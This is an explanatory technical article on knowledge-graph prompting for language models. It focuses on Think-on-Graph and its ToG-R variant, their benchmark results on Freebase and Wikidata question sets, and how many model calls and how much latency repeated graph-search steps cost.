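# Knowledge-graph prompting for language models: Think-on-Graph, MindMap and the cost of repeated calls

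## Knowledge graphs and how a language model can use one

Knowledge-graph prompting is a method of question answering in which a large language model receives facts from a knowledge graph and bases its answer on them. A knowledge graph is a structured database whose nodes are entities, such as people, cities and films, and whose edges are named relations between them. Researchers turned to the method because language models often produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations, and lack information that was not in their training data. Editing a graph also costs much less than retraining a model.

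Knowledge-graph prompting adds work to every question, and the amount varies widely between systems. In Think-on-Graph, a system from 2023, the model directs a step-by-step search of the graph, and one answer can take more than a dozen requests to the model. Other systems look up the facts once and send the model a single request. The practical dispute is whether the extra requests improve accuracy enough to justify the added time.

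*Position*, a review of the field (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists five points at which a knowledge graph can help a language model: the training text, the training process, later fine-tuning, the prompt, and a check on the finished reply. Knowledge-graph prompting adds graph knowledge to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It differs from Graph-of-Thought prompting, where the nodes are the model's own intermediate steps and no database is needed.

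### Triples, paths and the ontology

A single fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, written (entity, relation, entity). Three of them make a graph big enough to work with:

- (Canberra, capital of, Australia)
- (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese)
- (Anthony Albanese, member of, Australian Labor Party)

The first two come from *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the system. Drawn out, the graph would be four dots in a row with an arrow between each pair of neighbours. The direction of an arrow matters and is easy to lose. When Sun and colleagues tried turning triples into ordinary sentences for the model, their own example came out reversed, as "The capital of Canberra is Australia." A search can still follow an arrow either way, from Canberra to Australia or back.

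Answering the question "Who is the prime minister of the country whose capital is Canberra?" takes two triples. The search starts at an entity named in the question, called the topic entity, which here is Canberra. The first triple links Canberra to Australia, and the second links Australia to Albanese. This makes it a two-hop question, the simplest kind of multi-hop question, and the chain of triples is called a reasoning path. Asking for the prime minister's party would add a third hop.

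The number of paths multiplies with each hop because real nodes have many edges. If every entity had 20 edges, there would be 20 one-hop paths from Canberra, 400 two-hop paths and 8,000 three-hop paths, nearly all of them irrelevant. Any system that searches a large graph must therefore prune, which means discarding most candidate relations or entities before going further.

An ontology, or schema, is the fixed list of entity types and relation names that a graph's facts must use. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) define ontology and facts formally in *Beyond I.I.D*. The ontology is a subset of C × R × C and the facts are a subset of E × R × (C ∪ E ∪ L), where C is the set of classes (types), R the set of relations, E the set of entities and L the set of literal values such as dates and numbers. For example, "A country has a prime minister, who is a person" belongs to the ontology, and "Australia's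 prime minister is Albanese" is a fact. The distinction matters to a language model because users do not phrase questions in the ontology's vocabulary. If someone asks who "runs" Australia, either the model or the retrieval software has to match "runs" to the relation that this graph labels "prime minister".

### Freebase, Wikidata and SPARQL

Two public graphs supply the facts for most of the experiments. One is Freebase, which the company Metaweb launched in 2007 and Google acquired in 2010. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) reports that Freebase held more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities when it became read-only on 31 March 2015. Google shut down its programming interfaces in May 2016 (Douglas, 2016, *So long and thanks for all the data!*). The last copy is still available for download, though Google's *Data Dumps* page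 describes it as outdated. Researchers keep using Freebase because the standard test questions depend on it, so a system that scores well on those questions is giving answers that were correct in 2015 or earlier.

Wikidata is the alternative that is still maintained. Volunteers have edited it since October 2012 under the Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, and it now holds more than 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. Its schema is quite unlike Freebase's. In the summer of 2015, Pellissier Tanon and colleagues counted about 1,800 properties (relations, in the vocabulary above) in Wikidata and some 37,700 in Freebase. Freebase gives each entity one or more types, which determine the relations it can have. Wikidata instead records an entity's type with an ordinary relation, "instance of". It also stores claims with their sources and allows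 claims to contradict each other, for instance over a disputed border. A system with Freebase's relation names written into it must therefore be changed before it can run on Wikidata.

Software reads such graphs through a query language, usually SPARQL. A SPARQL query is a set of triples with blanks in them, and the database returns whatever fills the blanks. With the names simplified, the two-hop question becomes:

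```
SELECT ?person
WHERE {
  Canberra   capital_of       ?country .
  ?country   prime_minister   ?person .
}
```

The words with question marks are the blanks. Both lines must be true at once, so ?country can only be Australia and ?person can only be Albanese. A lookup like this is called a graph query, and it runs without a language model. A blank can also be in the middle of a triple, in place of the relation. Think-on-Graph uses one ready-made query of this kind to find every relation that leaves a given entity and another to find every relation that arrives at it. The model then chooses from those relations.

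### Three ways to answer

The simplest method is to give the model only the question and have it answer from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. The model then has no outside source for looking up facts or checking its answer.

A second way is to retrieve facts and add them to the prompt. Sun and colleagues write this as LLM⊕KG and call it loose coupling because the model does not take part in the search itself. In the version they illustrate, the model translates the question into a SPARQL query, the database runs it, and the result goes into the prompt. Other loosely coupled systems skip the translation and use conventional retrieval software to collect triples near the topic entity.

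In tight coupling, LLM⊗KG, the model chooses which paths to follow through the graph. It reads the relations around Canberra, picks some, checks which entities they lead to, and decides whether to continue or answer. Sun and colleagues motivate the design with an example in which the loosely coupled system's query fails because it needs a "majority party" relation that the graph lacks. The tightly coupled system instead finds the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model supplies Albanese's party from memory.

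The example is weaker evidence for steering than it seems, because the system that failed used an exact query, the most brittle form of loose coupling. A system that fetched the triples around Australia would probably have put the same prime-minister fact in the prompt, and the model could have filled the same gap. The argument for steering is stronger for long paths. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Open-World Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Knowledge Graph* that when a one-off retrieval misses a critical fact or brings back too much noise, the answer is likely to be wrong. A system that searches in rounds has more chances to find the fact. In both systems in the example, when the model fills a gap from memory, the graph supports only part of the answer.

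### What counts as single-pass grounding

Single-pass grounding is a strict form of loose coupling. The system retrieves evidence once and then makes one model call to answer. A model call is one prompt sent to the language model and the reply it returns. The model does not steer the search, meaning it does not choose which relations to follow or which entities to keep. Xu and colleagues use a similar term, "single-pass retrieval", for methods that retrieve all the relevant entities, relations or subgraphs in one operation. Their definition does not limit how often the system calls the model.

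A system that makes one call to extract the entities from the question and a second to write the answer is hard to classify. Xu and colleagues use the example of a question about where "Romney" went to university. Something has to connect that surname to the node Mitt Romney before any search can start. If a language model picks out the name, it fixes the starting point but doesn't choose a relation or discard an entity. Retrieval still happens once, and one call still turns the evidence into an answer. The system therefore qualifies as single-pass grounding, even though it makes two model calls and the second has to wait for the first.

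Conventional entity-linking software can do the same job and reduce the total to one call. An experimenter can do the same by giving the system the correct topic entity in advance. Xu and colleagues describe this practice as nearly universal in the literature, but real users do not supply the entity. A fair comparison of two systems has to handle this step the same way in both.

Two other designs fall outside the definition. A model that writes a SPARQL query chooses the relations and so steers the search, even though the system queries the database only once. A system that retrieves once but then uses several model calls to condense the evidence before answering does not meet the last condition. Ranking triples with a small text-similarity program, however, counts as part of retrieval because it does not prompt the language model.

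### The test questions and how researchers score them

Three question sets recur in the experiments, all with answers drawn from Freebase. The oldest is WebQSP, from *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016). It pairs 4,737 questions with SPARQL queries that experts prepared. The questions come from Google query logs, according to *FlexKBQA* (2023). One of them is "who voiced meg on family guy?", whose topic entity is Meg Griffin. Hop counts depend partly on how a graph stores its facts, and this seemingly one-step question takes two hops in Freebase, from Meg to an unnamed node for one television appearance and then to the actor. Freebase uses such in-between nodes wherever a fact has more than two participants; here the node also records the series and the fact that the performance was a voice role.

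*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) introduced ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of 34,689 harder questions built from those in WebQSP. A program made the WebQSP queries more complex, and paid crowd workers rephrased the results in natural English. For example, the program took the query for "What movies have robert pattinson starred in?" and added the condition that the producer was Erwin Stoff. About 45% of the questions are compositions, in which the answer to one part is used in the next, as in "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" Another 45% are conjunctions like the Pattinson question, and the rest involve comparatives and superlatives. Talmor and Berant concede that the mix is artificial, since a program rather than a person decided what to ask.

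GrailQA is the largest, with 64,331 questions across 86 subject domains. Gu and colleagues built it to test whether trained systems could handle relations absent from their training examples. One question is "Which tropical cyclone has affected Palau and part of Hong Kong?", and reaching the answer, Typhoon Sanba, takes three relations. GrailQA is usually labelled "multi-hop", but 44,340 of its questions (69%) use a single relation, so it is a weaker test of long paths than the label suggests.

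The usual score is Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's first answer matches a reference answer. Sun and colleagues report exact-match accuracy under this name. Hits@1 gives full credit for one correct answer even when a question has several. For example, GrailQA includes the question of which bipropellant rocket engine has fewer than three chambers, and the reference lists two, the RD-114 and the RD-112. A system that names only the RD-114 scores 1 on Hits@1. Yih and colleagues scored WebQSP with F1, which combines precision (the share of the given answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the system gives). The same answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × ½ ÷ (1 + ½), or about 0.67. Nearly a third of GrailQA's questions have more than one answer, so Hits@1 and F1 figures are not directly comparable.

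The baseline for a graph-based system is how well the language model answers from memory alone. In 2023 tests by Sun and colleagues, ChatGPT without a graph scored 63.3% on WebQSP, 37.6% on CWQ and 29.4% on GrailQA. A system could therefore score fairly well on WebQSP while getting little from its graph.

### Four kinds of cost

The bill depends on the total number of model calls, while the user's wait depends on the longest chain of calls that must run one after another. Suppose a system asks the model which relation to follow from Canberra, then which to follow from Australia, and then for the answer. It makes three calls, and the chain is also three calls long because each prompt contains the result of the previous step. If the first step had found three entities and the system asked about each in a separate call, the total would rise to five. The chain would still be three calls long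 because the three middle calls could run at the same time.

Graph queries are the third source of overhead. They don't need a language model, and simple ones are often fast, but selecting evidence from a graph can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues cite delays of more than 600 seconds for complex subgraph selection on dense graphs, so even a system that calls the model only once can be slow.

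The fourth is tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill text. A single call that carries hundreds of triples can use more tokens than several short calls. Repeated calls also add tokens because each prompt has to restate the question and its instructions, often with worked examples.

Systems that run on Freebase or Wikidata start with an existing graph. An organisation that has only documents must first build one. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which indexing a million tokens of text with GPT-4 took 281 minutes.

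## Think-on-Graph: the model steers a search of the graph

Think-on-Graph answers a question with a beam search, which builds paths one step at a time, keeps only the best N (the width) partial paths after each step, and runs for at most D (the depth) steps. The language model itself picks the best paths, without extra training. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper for 2024. The code is public as IDEA-FinAI's *ToG*, with one program for Freebase and another for Wikidata.

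### The Canberra question, step by step

Sun and colleagues work through an example with a width of 3. The question is which party now has the majority in the country where Canberra is located.

The model begins by extracting the topic entities from the question, up to N of them. Here there is only Canberra. Software then looks up every relation that leaves Canberra or arrives at it. The model reads the list of relation names and keeps the three that seem most useful, which gives the search three unfinished paths:

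- (Canberra, capital of, ?)
- (Canberra, country, ?)
- (Canberra, territory, ?)

Choosing relations before entities keeps the lists short. A graph might link Australia to thousands of towns through one relation, and the model can reject that relation without reading the towns' names.

Graph queries now find the entities that each relation leads to. "Capital of" and "country" both lead to Australia, and "territory" leads to the Australian Capital Territory. The model scores the entities each relation reached so that the system can drop the weaker ones, but in this round each relation reached only one, so none are dropped. Two of the three paths end at Australia, so the search continues from only two entities despite its nominal width of 3.

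Next the model checks whether the completed triples are enough to answer the question. They don't mention political parties, so the search repeats the cycle one step deeper, starting from Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The "prime minister" relation then leads from Australia to Anthony Albanese. The model judges this two-triple path sufficient, supplies Albanese's party from memory, and answers that the Labor Party has the majority. This answer is still correct, as *Australia’s PM Albanese is re-elected with expanded majority* (Westcott, 2025) reported the party's win in the May 2025 election.

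When a search reaches depth D without the model judging the paths sufficient, the system discards every triple it has collected, including any that were relevant but incomplete. It then asks the model to answer from memory, given only the question. A user can therefore wait through the longest possible search and receive much the same answer the model would have given at the start.

### What each prompt contains

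The model receives a different prompt at each stage.

| Stage | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Finding topic entities | The question | The entities named in it |
| Pruning relations | The question, one entity and the relations found at it | The most useful relations, each with a score from 0 to 1 |
| Pruning entities | The question, one relation and the entities it leads to | A score from 0 to 1 for each entity |
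| Checking sufficiency | The question and the triples on the current paths | Yes or No |
| Answering | The question and the same triples | The answer |

The prompts for pruning, checking and answering also include worked examples that show the model what a good reply looks like.

The instructions for checking and answering both tell the model to use its own knowledge alongside the triples. The model can therefore output "Yes" at the checking stage even if the graph doesn't contain the answer, as the Canberra example shows.

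Both pruning prompts require the model's scores to add up to 1. A lone candidate therefore scores 1 however irrelevant it is, and Australia scored 1 in the example only because it was the sole candidate. *Tournament on Path* (Xiang and Wu, 2026), a master's thesis that builds on Think-on-Graph, reports that the model also tends to give extreme scores of 0 or 1, or the same score to many candidates, which leaves the system little basis for choosing among them. When an entity has too many neighbours for one prompt, the system samples them at random and may miss the relevant one.

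Xiang and Wu replace the random sample with a text-similarity filter, and the scores with a tournament in which the model compares a few candidates at a time and picks the better ones. Both versions they built beat Think-on-Graph on CWQ, WebQSP, GrailQA and WebQuestions. But in the version that compares candidates in pairs, finding the best three out of 30 can take 72 comparisons.

The pruning prompts also leave out the path so far. When the model chooses among Australia's relations, the prompt includes the question and the name "Australia" but not the route from Canberra. Xiang and Wu consider this a flaw because a relation that looks useful in isolation may make no sense as the next step of a path.

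An experiment in *Bounded Path Context* (Shan and Luo, 2026) suggests that omitting the earlier steps does little harm, at least with a capable enough model. Shan and Luo built a similar search and varied how many earlier steps the model could see when it chose a relation. On WebQSP, the 9-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5 reached an F1 of 0.485 with no earlier steps, 0.487 with one and 0.472 with the full path. The 4-billion-parameter version did better with some context, scoring 0.473, 0.490 and 0.486 in the same three settings on WebQSP, and 0.265, 0.297 and 0.287 on CWQ. One earlier step can clarify an entity's role in the search, but a long history can distract the model with names that no longer matter.

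### ToG-R: relation chains and random entities

Sun and colleagues also designed ToG-R, a variant that needs fewer model calls because the model prunes only relations, not entities. The full system represents a path as a series of complete triples, whereas ToG-R uses a relation chain, (e₀, r₁, r₂, …, r_D), which records the topic entity e₀ and the relations followed from it but none of the entities in between. The Canberra path becomes (Canberra, capital of, prime minister).

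ToG-R still looks up the entities at the end of each chain. It shows the model all of these entities and the chains, and asks whether they suffice. If the answer is no, the software picks N of the entities at random and continues from there. Picking at random removes half of the pruning calls.

The software can pick entities at random because entities at the end of the same relation are usually of the same type, and entities of the same type tend to have the same relations. If a chain has reached 20 rivers and the question asks about a river's mouth, any of the 20 will show the model that a "mouth" relation exists, so the software's pick hardly affects the choice of the next relation.

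ToG-R's random choice of entities matters a great deal when the question depends on one particular entity. One of the paper's test cases asks who influenced Arthur Miller and was himself influenced by Lucian, the ancient satirist. The full system found a path from Miller to Shakespeare and from Shakespeare to Lucian. If the graph listed ten influences on Miller and ToG-R took three at random, Shakespeare would be among them 30% of the time. The full system has a related weakness because, working from Miller's side, the model must choose whether to keep Shakespeare before the search has reached any link between Shakespeare and Lucian, so it has to rely on what it learned in training or on a guess.

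ToG-R has an advantage where entities have no names, as with Freebase's intermediate nodes, because a model cannot sensibly score them. To find the state of the college where Sampson Salter Blowers was a graduate student, ToG-R followed a "student" relation and then an "institution" relation to Harvard College, and the model supplied Massachusetts from memory. Neither plain prompting nor chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced an answer.

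### Results in 2023

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo (which they call ChatGPT), GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat on nine question sets, with N and D both set to 3. They used Freebase for WebQSP, CWQ, GrailQA, WebQuestions and SimpleQuestions, and Wikidata for the other four. Each question in SimpleQuestions needs only one triple. In T-REx and Zero-Shot RE, the model must supply the missing entity in a triple, and in Creak it must judge whether a statement is true. To save money, the researchers tested only 1,000 randomly chosen questions each from GrailQA and SimpleQuestions.

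The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Chain-of-thought prompting here uses no graph. The last column shows the best earlier fine-tuned system, meaning one trained specifically for the task.

| Question set | ChatGPT, chain-of-thought | ChatGPT, Think-on-Graph | GPT-4, Think-on-Graph | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 62.2 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| CWQ | 38.8 | 57.1 | 67.6 | 70.4 |
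| GrailQA | 28.1 | 68.7 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| QALD10-en | 42.9 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| SimpleQuestions | 20.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 85.8 |
| WebQuestions | 48.5 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 56.3 |
| T-REx | 32.0 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
| Zero-Shot RE | 28.8 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 74.6 |
| Creak | 90.1 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 88.2 |

With GPT-4, Think-on-Graph beat the best fine-tuned system on six of the nine datasets, a strong result for a method with no training. Some of the margins were thin, such as the half-point lead on WebQSP, which amounts to about eight questions out of 1,639.

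The fairest way to measure what the graph adds is to compare the same model with and without it. GPT-4 scored 67.3 on WebQSP with chain-of-thought prompting and 82.6 with Think-on-Graph, a gain of 15.3 points. On CWQ, its score rose from 46.0 to at least 67.6. Sun and colleagues report GPT-4's score without a graph for only these two datasets.

Think-on-Graph's largest claimed improvements come from comparing two different models. The paper reports gains over methods without a graph of 51.8 points on GrailQA and 42.9 on Zero-Shot RE, which are GPT-4's scores with the graph minus ChatGPT's best scores without it. With ChatGPT in both conditions, the gains are 39.1 and 42.6 points. The graph clearly helped on both datasets, but about a quarter of the stated gain on GrailQA came from switching to a better model.

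Think-on-Graph's weakest result against fine-tuned systems was on SimpleQuestions, where it scored 53.6 with ChatGPT and 66.7 with GPT-4, while the best trained system scored 85.8. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is better suited to multi-hop questions. But compared with ChatGPT alone, the graph added 33 points on SimpleQuestions and only 14 on WebQSP, which suggests the opposite. Stronger support for their view comes from grouping the WebQSP and CWQ questions by the number of relations in the reference query. As that number rose, chain-of-thought scores generally fell, Think-on-Graph's fell less, and the gap between them tended to widen.

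Stronger models gained more from the graph. On CWQ, the better variant for each model improved on chain-of-thought prompting by 18.5 points for Llama-2, 20.1 for ChatGPT and 23.5 for GPT-4. Sun and colleagues also argue that a cheap model with a graph can replace an expensive one without. Their CWQ results support this, as Llama-2 with either variant beat GPT-4's chain-of-thought score. On WebQSP, Llama-2 beat GPT-4's 67.3 only with ToG-R, scoring 68.9, compared with 63.7 with the full system.

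Freebase's age affects the scores too. One CWQ question asks for the spring training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies baseball team. Chain-of-thought prompting produced "Spectrum Field", which Sun and colleagues give as the actual name. Think-on-Graph returned the old name from Freebase, "Bright House Field", which counts as correct because it matches the reference answer.

### Choosing relations matters more than choosing entities

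Sun and colleagues report contradictory scores for the two variants on CWQ. In their main results, ToG-R leads the full system by 58.9 to 57.1 with ChatGPT and by 69.5 to 67.6 with GPT-4. In their comparison of language models, the scores are swapped. ToG-R's lead is probably correct, because an appendix repeats it and every table that covers Llama-2 also shows ToG-R ahead on CWQ with that model, by 57.6 to 53.6. The paper also gives two GrailQA scores for ToG-R with ChatGPT, 56.4 in one table and 66.4 in another.

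If ToG-R did win on CWQ, then having the model choose entities did not improve accuracy on the set with the most complex questions. On WebQSP the full system led by less than a point with ChatGPT and GPT-4 and trailed by five points with Llama-2. On SimpleQuestions it led by about eight points with either OpenAI model. Sun and colleagues attribute the full system's leads to the extra information in intermediate entities. That can't fully explain the lead on SimpleQuestions, where the correct path is one triple long and has no intermediate entity.

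Shan and Luo's results with a much newer model suggest the same thing. In their search, the model chose the relations, but software took the first few entities that each relation led to, and there was no separate sufficiency check. They compared it with their own re-implementation of Think-on-Graph, which included entity pruning and the checks. All the runs in the table used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and the scores are F1, so they are not comparable with the 2023 percentages.

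| Method | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| No graph, chain-of-thought | 0.260 | 0.188 |
| Relations and entities chosen at random | 0.186 | 0.147 |
| Think-on-Graph, re-implemented | 0.465 | 0.281 |
| Simpler search, full path shown | 0.472 | 0.274 |
| Simpler search, best setting | 0.487 | 0.287 |

The simpler search did about as well as Think-on-Graph. Random steering did worse than having no graph at all, so access to the facts did not help without a sensible choice of relations. Shan and Luo treat the re-implementation as a diagnostic check. It is limited as a retest of the 2023 system because each search ran inside a small portion of Freebase prepared for that question, with the topic entities supplied. Still, together with the ToG-R results, it suggests that most of the benefit of steering comes from choosing relations.

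### Depth, width and prompt format

Sun and colleagues ran ablations, tests that change one part of a system at a time, on 1,000 random questions each from WebQSP and CWQ. They tried depths and widths from 1 to 4. Accuracy rose with both, but going deeper than 3 added little because few of the questions need more than three relations. They chose 3 for both to balance accuracy against computation.

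The Think-on-Graph paper also tests three ways of writing the paths in the prompt: triples in brackets, sequences that join entities and relations with arrows, and English sentences made from the triples.

| Variant and format | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph, triples | 58.8 | 76.2 |
| Think-on-Graph, sequences | 57.2 | 73.2 |
| Think-on-Graph, sentences | 58.6 | 73.0 |
| ToG-R, sequences | 59.2 | 75.1 |
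| ToG-R, sentences | 50.1 | 67.3 |

Triples worked best for the full system, though they beat sentences by only 0.2 points on CWQ. ToG-R cannot use triples because its chains leave out the intermediate entities. Sentences lowered its scores by 9.1 points on CWQ and 7.8 on WebQSP, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the length of the resulting prompts.

Accuracy also generally improved as the researchers added worked examples to the prompts. It was highest with five examples for the full system and four for ToG-R. With no examples, the full system did better than ToG-R.

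### Why a single path fails

Sun and colleagues also tested a search that kept only the most plausible path at each step. It scored 46.1 on WebQSP, down from 76.2, and 30.1 on CWQ, down from 58.8. Chain-of-thought prompting with no graph scored higher on both, at 62.0 and 37.6.

Errors accumulate when a search cannot go back. Each hop involves choosing a relation and an entity, so a two-hop question involves four choices. As an invented example, if the model ranks the right candidate first 80% of the time, a search that keeps one path makes all four choices correctly with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the right candidate is among the model's top three 95% of the time, a search that keeps three paths retains the right one in about 81% of cases. A modest improvement at each step can therefore double the chance of reaching the answer.

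The scores fell below those of a model with no graph, which suggests that the model often accepted a wrong path as sufficient and based its answer on it. Lost paths alone do not explain the drop, because when a search finds nothing useful, the system is supposed to answer from the model's memory and should then do about as well as the model does unaided. With several paths in the prompt, the model can compare them and ignore the bad ones. In the Arthur Miller case, one of the three final paths ran from Miller through an unnamed education node and back to Miller, but it did no harm because the path through Shakespeare was there as well.

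Keeping only one path also works poorly for questions that combine two conditions, such as the CWQ question about Robert Pattinson and the producer Erwin Stoff. The natural approach is to search from both people and see where the paths meet, but a single-path search has to drop one of the two starting points at the first step.

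## Why Think-on-Graph needs many calls

Keeping several paths protects a search against one bad choice, but each extra path adds model calls. Sun and colleagues calculate that Think-on-Graph makes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls for a search of width N and depth D. They usually set both to 3, which gives a maximum of 22 calls per question.

### Where the 22 calls come from

Every step of the search involves three kinds of call:

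- Pruning relations takes up to N calls, one for each entity the search has reached.
- Pruning entities takes up to N more, one for each relation the model kept.
- Checking whether the paths are sufficient takes one.

A step therefore takes at most 2N + 1 calls, and D steps take at most 2ND + D. Writing the answer takes one more call, for a total of 2ND + D + 1. With a width and depth of 3, that is at most seven calls per step, or 22 in total. A failed search needs just as many, because the system still makes a final call to answer from memory.

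ToG-R chooses entities at random, so each step needs only N + 1 calls. Its maximum is ND + D + 1 calls, or 13 with the same settings.

Neither formula includes the number of neighbours an entity has, because the model receives all of an entity's relations in one prompt. An entity with 200 relations needs one call, the same as an entity with five, but its prompt is longer.

The bound is approximate. It leaves out topic-entity extraction, which adds one call if the language model does it and raises the maximum to 23. But a question with a single topic entity needs only one relation-pruning call in the first step instead of three, which lowers the maximum to 20.

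For the Canberra question, the first step takes one call to choose among Canberra's relations, three to score the entities those relations lead to, and one to check the result. The second step starts from Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, so it takes two calls to prune relations, up to three to prune entities, and one for another check. The call that generates the answer brings the total to 12. The three scoring calls in the first step were unnecessary because each chosen relation led to only one entity. Skipping them would reduce the total to nine.

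### Which calls have to wait for others

Calls from different steps cannot easily share a prompt, because the options at each step depend on the previous choice. For example, the software looks up Australia's relations only after the model picks "capital of" or "country", so the model cannot choose "prime minister" before then. Within a step, too, the model cannot score entities until it has chosen the relations that lead to them, and it cannot check triples until they are complete. The software could fetch every possible continuation in advance and let the model choose whole paths at once, but the prompt might then have to hold thousands of paths.

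Calls of the same kind within a step are independent. The prompt about Australia's relations contains nothing from the model's reply about the Australian Capital Territory, so the software can send both prompts at the same time and compare the scores when the replies arrive. Each step then takes three rounds of calls, one each for relations, entities and the check. The whole search takes 3D + 1 rounds, or 10 at a depth of 3, and ToG-R takes 2D + 1, or 7. These round counts are derived from the order of steps in the published algorithm. Sun and colleagues give only the total number of calls.

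Suppose every call takes one second and graph queries take no time. The model alone answers in one second. A full Think-on-Graph search takes 22 seconds if the calls run one at a time and 10 seconds if the independent ones run in parallel. ToG-R takes 13 and 7 seconds, respectively.

Calls vary in length, and a round lasts as long as its slowest call. Suppose each call is equally likely to take one second or two. Then 22 calls in a row take 33 seconds on average. A round of three simultaneous calls takes 1.875 seconds on average, because all three take one second only one time in eight. The search has six such rounds and four single calls, which together take about 17 seconds. Running calls side by side therefore roughly halves the wait, a slightly smaller saving than if every call took the same time.

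A program could start the next round of relation pruning while the sufficiency check is still running, because the check decides only whether to stop. At a depth of 3, this would cut the longest search from 10 rounds to 8. But it would waste up to three calls whenever the check finds that the paths are already sufficient.

Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi (2026), in *SpecHop*, apply the same idea to slow tools such as web search. A faster but less reliable source predicts what the tool will return, and the model continues from that prediction while the tool runs. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards the work that depended on it. This reduced waiting times by up to 40% on multi-hop questions.

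The method would save Think-on-Graph much less time on a local database, because it shortens only the wait for the tool, not the time the model takes. Saberi and colleagues calculate that, with ideal checking, the share of time saved is p(1 − α) ÷ (1 + β), where p is the chance that a guess is right, α is the time a guess takes relative to the tool, and β is the model's time relative to the tool. If guesses are right 80% of the time and take a tenth of the tool's time, the saving is 60% when the tool is five times slower than the model (β = 0.2). It falls to about 7% when the model is ten times slower than the tool (β = 10), as it can easily be with simple graph queries.

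### How many calls the searches actually made

Most searches stop before they reach the limit. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 14.3 calls per question on CWQ, 11.2 on WebQSP and 10.4 on GrailQA. The lowest average was 7.6, on Zero-Shot RE. Later counts by other groups differ. *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) reports an average of 22.6 on CWQ, which is above the supposed maximum of 22 and probably reflects other settings or a different way of counting.

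The averages also suggest that many searches run longer than the question requires. A search that begins at one topic entity and stops after one step makes at most six calls: one for relations, three for entities, one for the check and one for the answer. On SimpleQuestions, where a single triple contains the answer, the average was 8.7 calls, so many searches must have continued to a second step, either because the first step missed the right triple or because the model rated it insufficient.

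Sun and colleagues estimate that a full search takes "about 21 times longer" than asking the model alone. They calculated this from the number of calls rather than measuring it, assuming that all calls take equally long and that none overlap. The true ratio could be well below 21, because a pruning call returns only a short list of scores, while a model answering alone may write several paragraphs if it reasons step by step. Slow graph queries would raise the ratio.

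The Think-on-Graph paper also argues that the method's actual number of calls is closer to that of ordinary methods such as self-consistency, which has the model answer the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The comparison is fair for cost but not for waiting time, since self-consistency can send all its calls at once. It also helps show whether extra calls improve results by themselves. With ChatGPT and no graph, self-consistency scored 45.4 on CWQ and 61.1 on WebQSP, compared with 57.1 and 76.2 for Think-on-Graph, so repeated attempts from memory did not make up for the missing facts.

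### Cheaper pruning and what it costs in accuracy

Pruning accounts for 18 of the 22 calls, so those are the obvious ones to cut. Sun and colleagues tried replacing the language model at this stage with either of two much faster tools. BM25 is a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. SentenceBERT is a small neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares those, so it can match phrases with similar meanings but different words. With either tool, the language model only has to check the paths and write the answer, which takes D + 1 calls, or four at a depth of 3.

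The researchers tested both tools on the samples of 1,000 questions that they used for their other ablations.

| Pruning tool | Think-on-Graph, CWQ | Think-on-Graph, WebQSP | ToG-R, CWQ | ToG-R, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.4 | 58.7 | 49.4 | 57.3 |
| SentenceBERT | 51.7 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 60.1 |
| ChatGPT | 58.8 | 76.2 | 59.2 | 75.1 |

Using BM25 or SentenceBERT to reduce the number of calls lowered the scores by an average of 8.4 points on CWQ and 15.1 on WebQSP. Chain-of-thought prompting without a graph scored 37.6 on CWQ and 62.0 on WebQSP. Relative to that baseline, the full system with SentenceBERT kept two-thirds of the graph's benefit on CWQ with four calls instead of 22, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff. On WebQSP it kept less than a third, and BM25 did worse than using no graph at all.

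For the full system, the gap between BM25 and SentenceBERT was far larger on WebQSP than on CWQ. One possible reason is that BM25 can only match words, and WebQSP's questions are short search queries that share few words with Freebase's relation names. The longer CWQ questions give both tools more to match.

A wider beam recovers part of the loss, because the right path can stay in the search even if the tool ranks it fourth or fifth. The extra paths add no model calls when pruning no longer uses the language model. When Sun and colleagues raised the width from 3 to 5 with SentenceBERT, the WebQSP score rose from 66.3 to 68.5. They expect further gains from even wider beams, though each extra path also lengthens the prompts for checking and answering.

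Their other proposal is to keep the language model as the judge but put all the candidates at one stage into a single prompt. For example, the software lists the relations of both Australia and the Australian Capital Territory and asks for the best three overall. Pruning then takes two calls per step at any width, and the maximum number of calls falls to 2D + D + 1, or 10. Sun and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this version.

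*Think-on-Graph 2.0* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the successor system, uses such a prompt for relations. Ma and colleagues describe both options and note that the combined one is faster and lets the model consider how several paths relate to each other. It should also make the scores easier to compare, since the only relation at an entity would no longer score 1 by default. But the combined prompt is longer, and they warn that a weak model may struggle when every entity has a long list of relations.

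The table compares these designs at a width and depth of 3. Again, the numbers of rounds follow from the order of the steps.

| Design | Most model calls | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 22 | 10 |
| ToG-R | 13 | 7 |
| Think-on-Graph, combined prompts | 10 | 10 |
| ToG-R, combined prompts | 7 | 7 |
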